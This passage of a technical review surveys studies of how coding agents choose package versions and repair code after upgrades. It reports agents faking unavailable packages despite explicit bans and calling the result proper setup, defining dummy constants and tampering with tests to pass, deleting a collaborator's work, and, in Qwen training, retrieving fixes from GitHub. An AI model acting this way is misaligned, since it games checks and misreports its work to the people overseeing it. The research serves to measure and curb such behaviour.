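| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7% | 51.9% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.0% | 54.6% | 25.0% |

The instruction barely helped, although most of the vulnerabilities were public before the models' cutoffs. A model may have read about a flaw without being able to recall which releases it affects. Supplying versions also made more of the code run. On the second set of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass rate rose from 7.32% to 45.87%, mainly because the packages now installed successfully.

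### Agents that can look versions up

An agent with a command line can look up package versions instead of relying on memory. *YUL*, by researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, describes a test of whether agents do so without being told to. The researchers took the ten most-downloaded packages in each of six ecosystems and, with a coding agent's help, wrote a one-line task around each. The tasks never mention a package. The numpy task, for example, asks for a new Python project for heavy calculations with arrays and matrices.

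Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenCode, running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, attempted each of the 60 tasks three times. A run counted as valid if the agent declared the expected package instead of doing without it. A valid run counted as stale if the declared version or range excluded the newest release as of 2 October 2026.

| Ecosystem | Stale runs, Claude Opus 5.5 | Stale runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
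|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

The overall rates depend heavily on the mix of ecosystems. Excluding GitHub Actions, which are ready-made steps for automated workflows, lowers the rates to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. The zeros for npm come from very few runs.

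How the agents added versions to the manifest explains much of the pattern. For Python, they mostly ran `uv add`, which finds the newest release in the registry and records it. For JavaScript, they used the equivalent npm command. GitHub Actions has no such command, so the agents typed versions from memory, such as actions/checkout@v4 when the newest release was v7.0.1. In the Rust runs that ended up with stale versions, the agents had also typed a version instead of running `cargo add`.

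Ecosystems also differ in other ways, so comparing two agents on the same Java tasks is more informative. Opus consulted Maven Central, the main Java registry, before writing the manifest in 24 of 30 runs. DeepSeek did so in only 14, mostly to check a single framework, and wrote its library versions from memory. It had three times as many stale runs as Opus. The agents also differ in model and harness, but the rest of the results show the same pattern of fewer stale runs with more registry checks.

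Looking up a version didn't always help. DeepSeek twice used a search service whose index was out of date. In another run, the lookup returned 26.7.0 as the newest release of a MySQL database connector, but DeepSeek still chose 9.7.0 "for predictability".

These results are some evidence against the idea that training in frozen environments leaves agents unable or unwilling to use a registry. Opus 5.5 consulted one in most of its Java runs without being prompted to. However, the researchers tested only finished models, so reinforcement learning could have strengthened or weakened this habit. Every task also started a new project, whereas an agent fixing a bug in a repository that already pins its package versions has much less reason to check a registry.

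### A check that makes the lookup compulsory

The KTH researchers then built a tool, also called YUL, that does the lookup for the agent. It is a hook, a program that the harness runs automatically before the agent writes a file or executes a command.

1. The agent tries to write a manifest, or to install a package at a particular version.
2. The hook extracts every declared package and fetches its newest stable release from the registry.
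3. If a pin or range excludes that release, or the package doesn't exist, the hook blocks the action and returns a correction, which for a stale version is the number of the newest release.
4. The agent tries again, and the hook checks the new attempt in the same way.

In a new set of runs with the hook installed, Opus first wrote a stale version 42 times and ended on the newest release in 39 of those cases (93%). DeepSeek first wrote a stale version 54 times and ended on the newest release in 52 (96%).

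DeepSeek failed twice, both times because it rejected the correction. OpenCode returns the hook's message as an error from the file-writing tool, and DeepSeek suspected a prompt injection, which is text planted to manipulate a model. It had never seen a version 7 of the action and concluded that "v7 doesn't exist". In several other runs it raised similar suspicions but accepted the correction after checking. Opus never raised such suspicions, probably because Claude Code's built-in instructions tell the model to treat messages from hooks as coming from the user. An agent can therefore trust its outdated memory over a correct lookup if it can't tell where the information came from.

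Two of Opus's three failures involved a part of the Rust manifest that the hook doesn't read. In the third, Opus kept an older version for compatibility.

The 93% and 96% figures are based on what the manifests declare, and the researchers did not test whether the finished programs worked. A model that learned numpy 1.26.4 in training may well write code for that version, and changing the number in the manifest doesn't change the code. Ashik and colleagues found that models often misused a new interface even when given its documentation.

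### When an older version is the better choice

Some of the stale versions were sensible choices, though the measure counts them as mistakes. Both agents pinned an older release of a Go tools package because later ones need a newer Go than the machine had. That task may explain all three of Opus's stale Go runs, since exactly one Go task was stale in each repetition. In a Kotlin project that had to run on Java 7, both agents usually chose an old Kotlin release that still supports it, and DeepSeek found one by building the project with successively older versions.

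A fairer measure would compare the agent's choice with the newest release that works on the given machine. This would take more work, because someone would have to build and test each candidate. The present measure is also lenient because it counts an open-ended range as up to date even if a lock file or an old toolchain makes the resolver install something older.

The newest release may also be too new to trust. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes an attack in September 2025, when someone stole an npm maintainer's credentials and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages. Together these packages have more than 2 billion downloads a week. The malicious code redirected cryptocurrency payments. npm removed it after about two hours, so anyone who waited a few days to update avoided it.

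Such a waiting period is called a cooldown. Since July 2026, GitHub's update tool Dependabot has by default waited three days before proposing a new release. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular repositories had adopted a cooldown before it became the default. Of the configurations with a general delay, 64.3% set it to seven days. In *package managers need to cool down*, Nesbitt (2026) cites a review of ten attacks, eight of which had a window of opportunity of less than a week.

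Package managers offer the same protection. Willison (2026) lists pnpm, Yarn, Bun, uv, pip and npm among those that added or extended such an option between September 2025 and February 2026. When Willison limited pip to releases at least four days old and requested a package updated three days earlier, pip installed the previous version. The option is the same date filter that builders use to recreate old environments, except that its cutoff moves forward every day. In uv, the exclude-newer option now serves both purposes.

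The main argument against waiting is that some releases fix security holes, which attackers can exploit until the fix is installed. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), a post on security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, relays a call for much faster patching now that AI finds more vulnerabilities. Dependabot delays only updates that are not security fixes, which answers most of this objection if the fixes are labelled correctly.

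*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects on moral grounds that people who wait to install new releases depend on others to install the malicious ones and get hacked first. This would be a serious problem if only victims detected attacks, but security researchers and automatic scanners also examine new releases, and they can keep doing so while ordinary users wait. Waiting also does nothing about accidental flaws, which can stay undiscovered for years, as Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* points out, and GitHub says much the same about backdoors that attackers leave dormant.

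YUL's rule conflicts with a cooldown. During those two hours in September 2025, a hook that accepts only the newest release could have led agents to choose the malicious one. The KTH researchers see cooldowns as part of the problem, because cooldowns keep projects on old code for longer. A hook could address both concerns by requiring the newest release that is at least three days old, with an exception for security fixes. Few of the stale runs would pass even under that rule. Version 4 of actions/checkout is three major versions behind, and DeepSeek's usual choice for the Java testing package JUnit was 5.11.4 when the newest release was 6.1.3.

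### Assuming that the machine is ready

Agents can also be wrong about what a machine already contains, as one might expect if they trained in fully prepared containers. In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Gemini Code Assist on 50 programming tasks in each of four languages. They described a clean Ubuntu machine with only the language's basic tools and asked for a complete project with a manifest listing every package, including indirect dependencies. They then ran each project in a matching container and returned any errors to the agent for up to ten rounds of repair.

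The assumption was clearest in the C++ tasks. Claude's first attempt failed in 32 of 50 tasks, and in 28 of those the project needed a system library, such as OpenSSL, that the container didn't have. The same mistake caused 5 of Codex's 28 failures and none of Gemini's 10. Claude had been told in the prompt that the machine was clean, but that wasn't enough to prevent the mistake. Claude and Codex repaired all 33 of these projects after the build failed with an error message about the missing library.

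Vangala and Malik blame training data from developers' well-equipped machines. Reinforcement learning in prepared containers would be an equally good explanation, and their experiment can't distinguish the two. But Claude had 28 cases and Gemini had none, which suggests that the assumption comes from particular agents rather than from the tasks.

The agents also disagreed widely about which packages a task needs. The researchers measured agreement by dividing the number of packages that both agents declared by the number that either declared. If one agent lists A, B and C and the other lists C and D, the agreement is 25%. Codex and Gemini averaged 7% agreement in JavaScript. Agreement was highest in Python, but still below 50% for every pair of agents. Claude did each task three times in separate conversations and never declared the same set of packages all three times.

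Disagreement isn't necessarily error, since several packages can do the same job and an agent may list indirect dependencies more or less completely. The comparison also ignores version numbers, so it can't show whether agents choose stale versions. But it does undermine any test that expects a particular package, including YUL's, which had to exclude the runs that didn't declare that package. Some of the choices were plainly unnecessary. In tasks that the researchers judged solvable with the standard library alone, Claude still added outside packages 91.8% of the time, averaged over the four languages.

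### When a package cannot be obtained

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a project report from Uppsala University, examines what agents do when a required package, unlike a missing system library, can't be installed. Matter built small repositories whose tests need an invented package that sits, for example, on a company server the agent can't access. The tests can pass only if the agent writes a fake version of the package or alters the tests, so the right response is to report that the setup is impossible.

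In SetupX, a published system for setting up repositories, an agent running Qwen3.5-Plus faked the package in all 16 runs without a rule against it and in 15 of the 24 runs where the prompt explicitly banned it. In one run, the agent recalled the ban, tried the company server again, and then built the fake package, describing this as "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround".

Matter then wrote a simpler agent to find out what would stop the cheating. For each condition, the table shows in how many of 16 runs the agent cheated.

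| Added to the basic agent | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| The tool and a general policy against cheating | 16 | 5 |
| The tool and a policy that forbids replacement packages | 2 | 0 |
| The tool, a ban in the prompt, and an automatic stop after a report | 0 | 0 |

The agents had to be told precisely what was forbidden. With a ban in the prompt but no reporting tool, Qwen cheated in only 3 of 16 runs, but in the other 13 it kept working until it ran out of steps. Under all of these measures, both models still set up a control repository that could be made to work. The samples are small, with only two impossible repositories.

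Calling all of this cheating is a little harsh. Programmers routinely write stand-ins for packages they can't run, and the basic agent's instructions asked it to make the tests pass and didn't forbid stand-ins. The fault is clearer in runs where the agent broke an explicit ban or presented the result as a working setup.

Lv and colleagues' model likewise made up answers when a tool failed permanently, perhaps because every problem in its training had a solution. The same cause could explain Matter's results, but Matter didn't test versions of the models from before reinforcement learning. The instructions clearly had an effect too. In Repo2Run, another setup system, the strongest safeguards failed in 13 of 16 runs, even after Matter had given the agent a proper reporting tool. They worked in all 16 once Matter replaced the system's prompt and stopped it from reminding the agent at every step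 to get the tests to pass.

This matters for training as well as testing, because builders now use setup agents to create the frozen environments. If such an agent fakes a private package and the image still passes the usual validation, every rollout on that task will run against the same invented package.

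## Testing whether agents can repair code after packages change

Upgrading a package involves choosing a current release and making the project's own code work with it. Several benchmarks now test the second step by changing the packages an existing project depends on and checking whether an agent can get the project working again. The best scores range from about 49% to 99%, largely because the benchmarks differ in which tasks they include and how much information the agent gets.

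### Four checks on an upgrade task

In *Update from Hell*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called DepBench from pull requests opened by update bots such as Dependabot. A bot raises a version number in the manifest and lock file, and if nothing breaks, the maintainers can merge that change as it stands. Luo and colleagues found 4,660 candidates for the benchmark, all merged requests in which a person had also edited the source code or tests, which suggests that the new version alone wasn't enough.

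Such a request may also contain unrelated work, so the researchers split each one into a manifest patch *m*, a repair patch *c* and a test patch *t*. Let *b* be the repository before the request, and let Ω be the result of installing, building and testing it. A task counts as valid only if

Ω(b) = pass,
Ω(b + m + t) = fail,
Ω(b + m + c + t) = pass, and
Ω(b + c + t) = fail.

One valid task comes from js-wacz, a JavaScript project that uses glob, a package for finding files by name pattern. Dependabot updated glob from version 8.1.0 to 10.3.3. The old code imports a single object and calls `glob.sync(path)`. Version 10 offers a separate function, `globSync`, which the code must import by name. The human repair changes the import and the call, and the test patch does the same in a test that used `glob.sync` to count files.

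| Source code | glob version | Tests | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 8.1.0 | Old | Pass |
| Old | 10.3.3 | New | Fail |
| Repaired | 10.3.3 | New | Pass |
| Repaired | 8.1.0 | New | Fail |

The old source fails with glob 10 because it imports something that the package no longer provides. The repaired source fails with glob 8 because `globSync` didn't exist yet. Running the repaired source with the old package filters out ordinary bug fixes that share a pull request with a version change, since those would work with either version. It also prevents an agent from passing by making the repair and skipping the upgrade.

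However, this check would probably make DepBench reject the repair of the GWAS validator, because `pd.concat` works in pandas 1.3.5 as well as in 2.3.1. Many maintainers introduce a replacement well before they remove the old function, so that users can switch early. The check tends to exclude these gradual upgrades, so abrupt changes are overrepresented in the benchmark.

None of the four runs combines the new package with the old source and old tests, so the checks don't show that the upgrade broke anything the existing tests would catch. In one task, from a tool that generates new TypeScript projects, the hidden test checks that the generated files name version 9 of the package manager pnpm instead of version 8. The old generator would presumably have kept running without an error. An agent has to work out that the generated files should change too.

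Only 203 candidates, about 4%, passed all the checks. Of these tasks, 68 are in JavaScript, 65 in Java, 40 in Go, 20 in Rust and 10 in Python.

The agent receives the old repository and a standard instruction naming the upgrade. It has an hour to change the manifest, install the new version and repair the code. Luo and colleagues add the held-out tests only after it stops. They remove later Git history and block the project's own GitHub pages, but let the agent download packages and read their documentation. The agent can therefore look up a migration guide, as a programmer would, but not the project's own repair. These repairs are public, so the models may still have seen them in training.

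### Half of the upgrades succeed

Luo and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and harness. Each one attempted every task once.

| Model | Copilot CLI | Codex | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 99 | 81 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88 | not tested | 79 | 84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57 | not tested | 53 | 57 |

The best combination, GPT-5.5 in GitHub's Copilot CLI, solved 100 of the 203 tasks (49.3%, 95% interval 42.5% to 56.1%). Sixty-five tasks went unsolved by every combination. The benchmark leaves out every upgrade that a bot could complete alone, so these results are not success rates for package upgrades in general.

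GPT-5.5's result varied by 30 tasks depending on the harness. Some of that difference has little to do with repairing code. In OpenCode, 36 of the failed GPT-5.5 runs ran out of time and 24 never attempted the upgrade, compared with 10 and 1 in Copilot CLI. In Claude Code, GPT-5.5 failed to install or build the project 38 times, compared with 9 in Copilot CLI.

The agents relied mostly on what was already on the machine. GPT-5.5 in Copilot CLI inspected the package's interface or source code in 151 runs and ran tests or builds in 169, but consulted documentation, release notes or a migration guide in only 18. In Codex, the same model consulted these sources in 97 runs but solved one task fewer. Reading more documentation evidently isn't enough by itself to solve more tasks, though the harnesses differ in too many other ways for this comparison to measure its value.

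Tasks were harder when the hidden tests changed in several ways at once. GPT-5.5 failed in all four harnesses on 29 of the 55 tasks whose tests mixed corrections with additions or deletions, compared with 8 of the 47 tasks that changed only test data or setup. The tests also changed more in the tasks it never solved (an average of 76 lines across four files) than in those it solved in all four harnesses (37 lines across two files). When more of the tests change, more of the program usually has to change too.

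GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are no longer the newest models. Luo and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to classify failures but didn't test it on the tasks, so current agents may well do better than 49.3%.

### Correct numbers of the wrong type

To find out why agents failed, Luo and colleagues had two language models, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol, label all 1,262 failed runs. A run could receive several labels.

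| Label | Failed runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete migration | 460 | 36.5% |
| Code runs but behaves wrongly | 397 | 31.5% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 361 | 28.6% |
| Installation or build failure | 215 | 17.0% |
| Out of time | 187 | 14.8% |
| No upgrade attempted | 154 | 12.2% |
| Error in the harness or a service | 74 | 5.9% |
| Tampering with tests | 71 | 5.6% |

The two models agreed only moderately, with a kappa score of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-6 Astra settled the differences, but the labels could still be wrong. The annotators could also see the human repair, so they may have mistaken a different but workable solution for an unfinished one.

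This may have happened in Luo and colleagues' example of incomplete migration. The Go project renoglaab uses a client library for GitLab, a code-hosting website. Version 1 of the library changed identifiers from `int`, whose size depends on the machine, to `int64`, which always has 64 bits. Two agents running GPT-5.5 updated the code that talks to GitLab, but converted the identifiers back to `int` in a helper function that lists merge requests. The hidden test expected a list of `int64` containing 1 but received a list of `int` containing 1.

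Luo and colleagues conclude that the agents failed to carry the change through the repository. But in the migration guide, which the paper quotes, the library's developers recommend either adopting `int64` in the user's own code or converting the values to `int`, and the agents converted the values. Changing the type everywhere is the better repair, because it also removes the size problem on 32-bit machines, but the hidden test ruled out a recommended method. OpenAI found the same sort of fault in SWE-bench Verified.

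The failure is clearer in ArcadeDB, a database that uses TinkerPop to run queries in a language called Gremlin. In TinkerPop 3.8.0, adding one to the largest 64-bit integer raises an overflow error, but ArcadeDB's existing test checked for a number. GPT-5.5 in Codex and in Copilot CLI added code that preserved the old arithmetic, and both repairs failed the hidden test, which checks for the error.

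The TinkerPop upgrade guide lists the new behaviour as a breaking change, so an agent could have found out about it, but the existing test checked for the old behaviour. An agent that upgrades a package and then works until the old tests pass will restore the old behaviour, even when the maintainers meant to accept the new one. Agents need some way other than running the tests to decide which ones are out of date.

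### What written repair instructions add

Luo and colleagues turned what they had learned into DepUpgrader, a short set of instructions that an agent loads before it starts work. It contains no solutions to particular tasks. The agent should

1. confirm that the manifest and lock file have the requested version,
2. read documentation for that exact version, or the installed package itself, and write down each old interface with its replacement and the evidence for it,
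3. search the repository for every use of the old interface, including aliases and wrappers,
4. make the smallest consistent set of edits, and
5. run the tests after the last edit, then search again for anything it missed.

With these instructions, GPT-5.5 solved 115 tasks instead of 100 in Copilot CLI, and 105 instead of 99 in Codex. Luo and colleagues compared the new totals with those from the original runs, but didn't repeat the original runs, and an agent's results vary from one run to the next. If 40 of the 203 outcomes changed at random between two identical runs, the totals would typically differ by about six, as much as the gain in Codex. The gain of 15 tasks in Copilot CLI is harder to attribute to chance.

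The researchers also wrote the instructions after studying failures on the same tasks. Testing the instructions on new upgrades would give a fairer estimate of how much they help elsewhere.

### Ninety-nine repairs out of a hundred

The results from TimeMachine-bench are much more encouraging. Fujii and colleagues began with 198,846 Python repositories and found 6,883 whose tests passed with packages from the repository's own date. They then used a date-filtered index to give each repository the package versions available on 31 July 2025, and ran the tests on Python 3.12.11. At least one test then failed in 2,535 of them (36.8%). This isn't a yearly rate, because the repositories vary in age, and some of the failures come from the newer Python version.

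More than half of the 2,535 were then excluded because their tests had timed out or the error arose inside a package, where editing the project wouldn't help. A programmer examined a random 196 of the remaining 1,145 to obtain 100 "verified" tasks. A task qualified if the programmer could repair the project's own code within two hours, without going back to older packages. The median repair changed two lines.

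The agent starts with the log of the failing tests. It may run the tests up to ten times but can't edit them. The researchers also ran the models on 100 tasks drawn at random from the 1,145, without this human selection.

| Model | Verified tasks repaired | Unselected tasks repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| GPT-5 | 91 of 100 | 53 of 100 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 90 of 100 | 61 of 100 |
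| GPT-4o | 76 of 100 | 27 of 100 |

Some repairs passed the tests but weren't neat. Fujii and colleagues measured the share of an agent's changed lines that the human had also changed, counting failed tasks as zero. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 78.0% and GPT-5 averaged 54.2%. GPT-5 often misjudged where an edit would end and left duplicate lines behind. In an audio project, the error message gave the function that should replace the removed `numpy.mat`, but GPT-5 rewrote all the matrix calculations instead. NumPy's developers discourage the old matrix type, so the rewrite has some merit, but a reviewer would have far more to check than a changed name.

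Another project uses pysnmp, a package for managing network devices, and a new release had moved several constants to a different module. Claude Sonnet 4 looked for them in a few places, didn't find them, and defined dummy constants instead. The import error disappeared and the tests passed, but any untested code that relied on the real values could now fail without warning.

Luo and colleagues cite a September 2026 report from Spotify about an automated upgrade that passed the company's safety checks and then broke for users. Later work may also build on a poor repair before anyone notices it. *SWE-Chain* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests agents on successive releases of a package, with each upgrade starting from the code the agent wrote for the previous one. The benchmark has 12 such chains from nine Python packages.

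### Why one benchmark looks so much easier

Claude Sonnet 4 is older than GPT-5.5, so better models can't be the reason for the higher scores on TimeMachine-bench. Task selection explains part of the difference. On an unselected sample, Claude Sonnet 4 made 75 repairs, down from 99. That score may overstate its ability because agents could edit the tests in that sample, or understate it because some of the tasks may be impossible without older packages.

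Letting the agent see the tests that decide its score probably matters at least as much. In TimeMachine-bench, the agent sees the exact error, changes a line and reruns those tests to check whether the error is gone. In DepBench, the agent may pass every test it can see and still fail, as happened with ArcadeDB. If TimeMachine-bench had included the ArcadeDB upgrade with its old test, preserving the old arithmetic would have been scored as correct.

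The repairs also differ in size, as does the work agents must do before starting them. In TimeMachine-bench the new packages are already installed, while in DepBench agents have to install them and deal with lock files and build tools in five ecosystems. Python alone doesn't seem to explain the high scores, since the best combinations solved only 6 of DepBench's 10 Python tasks, but ten tasks are too few to be strong evidence.

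*BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a third benchmark, helps separate installing a new version from adapting the code to it. It includes 178 migration tasks from 120 repositories, based on major upgrades of 23 widely used packages. As in TimeMachine-bench, the new version is already in the container, but the human solutions are far larger, averaging 282 lines across more than eight files.

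GPT-5.4 in Codex solved 44.4% of these tasks with the usual prompt and 48.6% with a prompt that encouraged it to search the web. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best model in the OpenHands agent, also solved 44.4%. The agents solved fewer than half the tasks even though they didn't have to install anything, so adapting the code is likely the main difficulty in DepBench too.

Web search helped only a little. When Chen and colleagues added search tools to OpenHands, migration scores rose for five of the eight models in their main comparison and fell for three, and none changed by more than five points. Agents could find information but often didn't turn it into an edit that suited the installed version.

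### Whether the upgrade caused the failure

Luo and colleagues object that some of BeyondSWE's migration tasks aren't migrations. Their example is a request from openbench, a project for evaluating language models, that is labelled a migration but reorganises multiple-choice tests and corrects the scoring of answers. They also argue that a task description derived from the human patch can reveal which interface to use or where to edit.

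As precautions, Chen and colleagues rewrote the descriptions to remove details of the solution, had four software engineers confirm that each task was a real migration, and ran the tests five times before and after the human patch. But all those runs used the new package, so tests for an ordinary scoring bug would also fail before the patch and pass after it. DepBench's extra run, which tests the repaired code with the old package, would have exposed many such cases.

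The objection rests on one named example, and Luo and colleagues don't estimate how many other labels are wrong. A few ordinary bug fixes among 178 tasks would hardly change the overall score. They would matter more to anyone using the benchmark to compare skill at migration with skill at fixing bugs, because mixing the two kinds of task hides any difference in skill.

### Changes that arrive while the agent is working

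In all these tests, the packages change before the agent starts or because the agent upgrades them. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when something changes halfway through a task. It uses matched continuations rather than separate runs, which would be misleading to compare because an agent might have failed even without the change.

1. The agent works normally until it has taken a set number of actions.
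2. The system saves the files, the conversation, the available tools and everything else about the run.
3. It restores that state twice. In the "clean" continuation, nothing changes. In the "shifted" one, the files, the task or some other part of the situation changes.
4. The agent finishes both, and the evaluator scores each under the requirements that then apply.

The benchmark has 120 scenarios and introduces each change at nine different points. All 17 systems did worse after the change. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but its score fell from 67.35% in clean continuations to 24.79% in shifted ones. It succeeded in both members of a pair 20.34% of the time.

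Huang and colleagues count a run as a failure if it fails any single check. The program must pass its tests, and the agent must preserve other people's valid work, avoid forbidden side effects and stay within a token budget. Shifted runs face extra checks. For instance, the agent must look at the current state after the change and before its next edit, so an agent that edits first fails even if it produces the right program. Part of the fall from 67% to 25% therefore comes from these extra checks.

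In one Django scenario, another developer adds a function that controls when two database operations can cancel each other out. GPT-5.6 Sol first used that function, then deleted it while finishing the original task. All 39 original tests passed, but the run failed because the other developer's function was missing. Failing the run was reasonable, and the usual benchmarks would not have caught the deletion.

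Most of the changes have nothing to do with packages. Huang and colleagues group the scenarios into 12 families of equal weight, and two of them come close. In one, a collaborator changes the code that the agent is working on or something it uses directly. In the other, the change affects something that the code uses only indirectly. These are GPT-6 Astra's rates of success in both continuations for some of the families:

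| What changes | Success in both continuations |
|---|---|
| Something the code uses indirectly | 57.3% |
| The real effect of an outside operation | 22.1% |
| A requirement that had been hidden becomes visible | 14.9% |
| A running process, port or cache | 0% |
| The rules for using a tool or session | 0% |
| Evidence goes out of date | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra handled indirect changes to code far better than one would expect from its overall score. Scores of zero in three families lower the total, which is not a reliable measure of how agents handle package updates.

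Even the two closest families are only loosely related to version drift. Huang and colleagues describe four cases from these families in full, and in all four, someone edits code inside the repository and no package moves to a new release. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with and without the change in two cases and failed with and without it in a third. In the fourth, the Django scenario, it succeeded without the change and failed with it.

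All 17 systems scored zero when tool rules changed or evidence went out of date. But a system scores only if it succeeds in both the clean continuation and the changed one. In the four published cases from these families, GPT-5.6 Sol failed the clean continuation, so the change can't have caused those failures.

Huang and colleagues also tried to help five of the systems by announcing the change, then letting the agent refresh its view of the current state, and finally removing the conversation from before the change. Together these steps added between 6 and 9 points. Removing the old conversation helped most for four of the five systems. What an agent has already read can apparently keep it working on a situation that no longer exists.

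### When old notes stop matching the software

Notes kept from earlier tasks can do similar harm. In *SKILL.nb*, El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026) gave agents 180 tasks on GitLab through a web browser. They tested three systems for saving what the agents had learned, running each on GitLab 18 once from a fresh start and once with notes from GitLab 15.

| System for saving notes | Fresh start | Notes from GitLab 15 |
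|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 88 of 180 | 62 of 180 |
| ReasoningBank | 90 of 180 | 70 of 180 |
| SKILL.nb | 110 of 180 | 111 of 180 |

From a fresh start, all three systems did better on GitLab 18 than on GitLab 15, so the new version wasn't harder in itself. The trouble came from notes that referred to buttons by identifiers or positions that had since changed. SKILL.nb checks the page before and after each saved step, and falls back on a written description when the saved code no longer fits the page.

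The comparison may overstate the damage, because the fresh runs could probably build up new notes, while the other runs returned to the GitLab 15 notes before every task. Some of the loss would then come from having no new notes. Still, unlike the package benchmarks, the design holds the model, the tasks and the software version constant and changes only the agent's earlier experience.

### Why low scores don't show overfitting to frozen training

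The package benchmarks don't control for a model's earlier experience. Luo, Fujii, Chen and their colleagues all tested finished models without comparing them to versions of the same models from before reinforcement learning or versions trained with changing packages. It's therefore impossible to tell from their scores how much is due to habits learned in frozen containers rather than outdated knowledge or the difficulty of the tasks.

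BeyondSWE allows a rough comparison between migration and other kinds of difficult task. GPT-5.4 in Codex, with the usual prompt, solved 44.4% of the migrations, 46.2% of the bugs that required information from other repositories and 41.7% of those that required scientific knowledge. If frozen training had left the agent especially weak at handling new versions, its migration score should have been clearly lower than the other two. It fell between them, even though the human patches for migration were the largest. This is only mild evidence against a special weakness, because the tasks aren't matched for difficulty and any mislabelled bug fixes would blur the contrast.

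The 30-task spread in GPT-5.5's DepBench results across four harnesses is another reason for caution. The model's training was the same in all four, and a difference that large could easily hide an effect of frozen versions.

GPT-5.5 inspected the package's interface or source code in roughly three quarters or more of its DepBench runs with each harness, rather than acting as if packages never change. But the instruction mentioned the upgrade, so these runs can't show whether it would have checked unprompted.

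Some individual failures, such as dummy constants and preserved arithmetic, look like habits an agent would learn from training to make the available tests pass. Frozen versions may not be the cause, because training on changing versions would teach the same habit if passing tests were still the only thing rewarded.

One of Chen and colleagues' cases comes closer to the suspected problem. An agent had to fix how test data loads in behave-django, a tool for testing Django websites, in a repository that used an old version of Django. The agent didn't check which version the container held. It assumed a much newer one, searched the web on that basis, and changed the `_pre_setup` method to a form that the old Django couldn't use. Frozen training might encourage agents to skip this check, but the agent's mistaken belief that it had a newer release presumably came from pretraining.

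## Training with varied versions and testing whether it helps

Testing whether frozen package versions do any harm in training requires changing the training. A builder could save each task with several sets of package versions, train one copy of a model on all of them, and compare it with a copy trained on only one set per task.

### What a builder can vary

| What varies | What the agent can practise | Main difficulty |
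|---|---|---|
| Package dates, within the declared ranges | Checking what is installed and writing code to suit it | In many variants the tests give the same result |
| Language version | Coping with removed modules and new warnings | Old packages may not install at all |
| Missing packages | Working out what a project needs and installing it | The agent needs somewhere to get packages |
| Upgrade tasks | Changing the manifest and adapting the code | Every task needs a known repair for the new version |
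| A change during the rollout | Noticing that earlier information is out of date | All rollouts in a group must meet the same change |
| Access to a registry mirror | Looking up releases and reading newer packages | A later release can contain the answer |

Package dates are the easiest thing to vary because a date-filtered index can produce several images from one manifest. Suppose a task asks for a summary row at the bottom of a table, and the builder makes one image with pandas 1.3.5 and another with 2.3.1. One group of eight rollouts could run in the older image and the next group of eight in the newer one. A patch that calls `append` would pass in the first group and fail in the second, so the agent would do better by checking the version or always using `concat`.

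Alternatively, the builder could grade every patch in both images, regardless of which one the agent worked in. A patch that calls `append` would then get no reward, even if its group ran under pandas 1.3.5. Comparisons within the group would stay fair because every patch would face the same tests. But this only makes sense if the project officially supports both versions and the task description states that. Otherwise, it would penalize an agent for correctly using a feature of the installed release.

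The PHP study showed that many date changes make no difference to the tests, so an agent could train on many pairs of images without encountering a version change that affects them. Changing the language version causes more breakage, but some of the breakage is inside old packages, where the agent can't fix it by editing the project.

*PIPer* suggests how much training with missing packages can help. The researchers first examined GPT-4o's setup scripts for 40 repositories. The most common fault, in 25% of them, was failing to install packages that the code used but the configuration files didn't list. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 228 repositories, first on scripts from a larger model and then with reinforcement learning. On a separate set of 420 repositories, the trained model set up 103 in at least one of five attempts, up from 32 before training.

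The skill didn't carry over to general command-line work. On Terminal-Bench's 80 tasks, the number solved in at least one of ten attempts fell from 8 to 4. Imitating the larger model's scripts seems to have caused the loss, because a copy trained only by reinforcement learning solved 9. That copy could set up 77 repositories. None of these models practised recovering from a failed installation, because each wrote its script in one go and another language model predicted whether the script would work.

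Upgrade tasks need real interface changes. *Bridge* (2026) describes how to collect them automatically by matching old functions with their replacements and finding projects that made the switch. Lam and colleagues' chains of successive releases are another possible source. In those chains, a broken import could spoil every later step, so the agent gets one chance to fix errors that stop the code from running.

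*Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models* (2024) is the closest precedent for changes during a rollout. It describes training models while the names, parameters and response formats of their tools change. The training system should introduce such a change at the same step in all eight rollouts of a GRPO group. If a new release reached one rollout at step 10 and another at step 40, the second agent might finish before the release affected its work and earn a higher score by luck.

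A registry mirror lets the agent practice looking things up, but it brings back the problem of leaked solutions. Alibaba's Qwen team (2026) left network access on while training Qwen3-Coder-Next because agents need it to read documentation and install packages. The agents learned to reconnect their repository to GitHub and retrieve the fix. The team then blocked any command that combined a repository link with a word such as git, curl or wget, and found that the cheating had effectively stopped.

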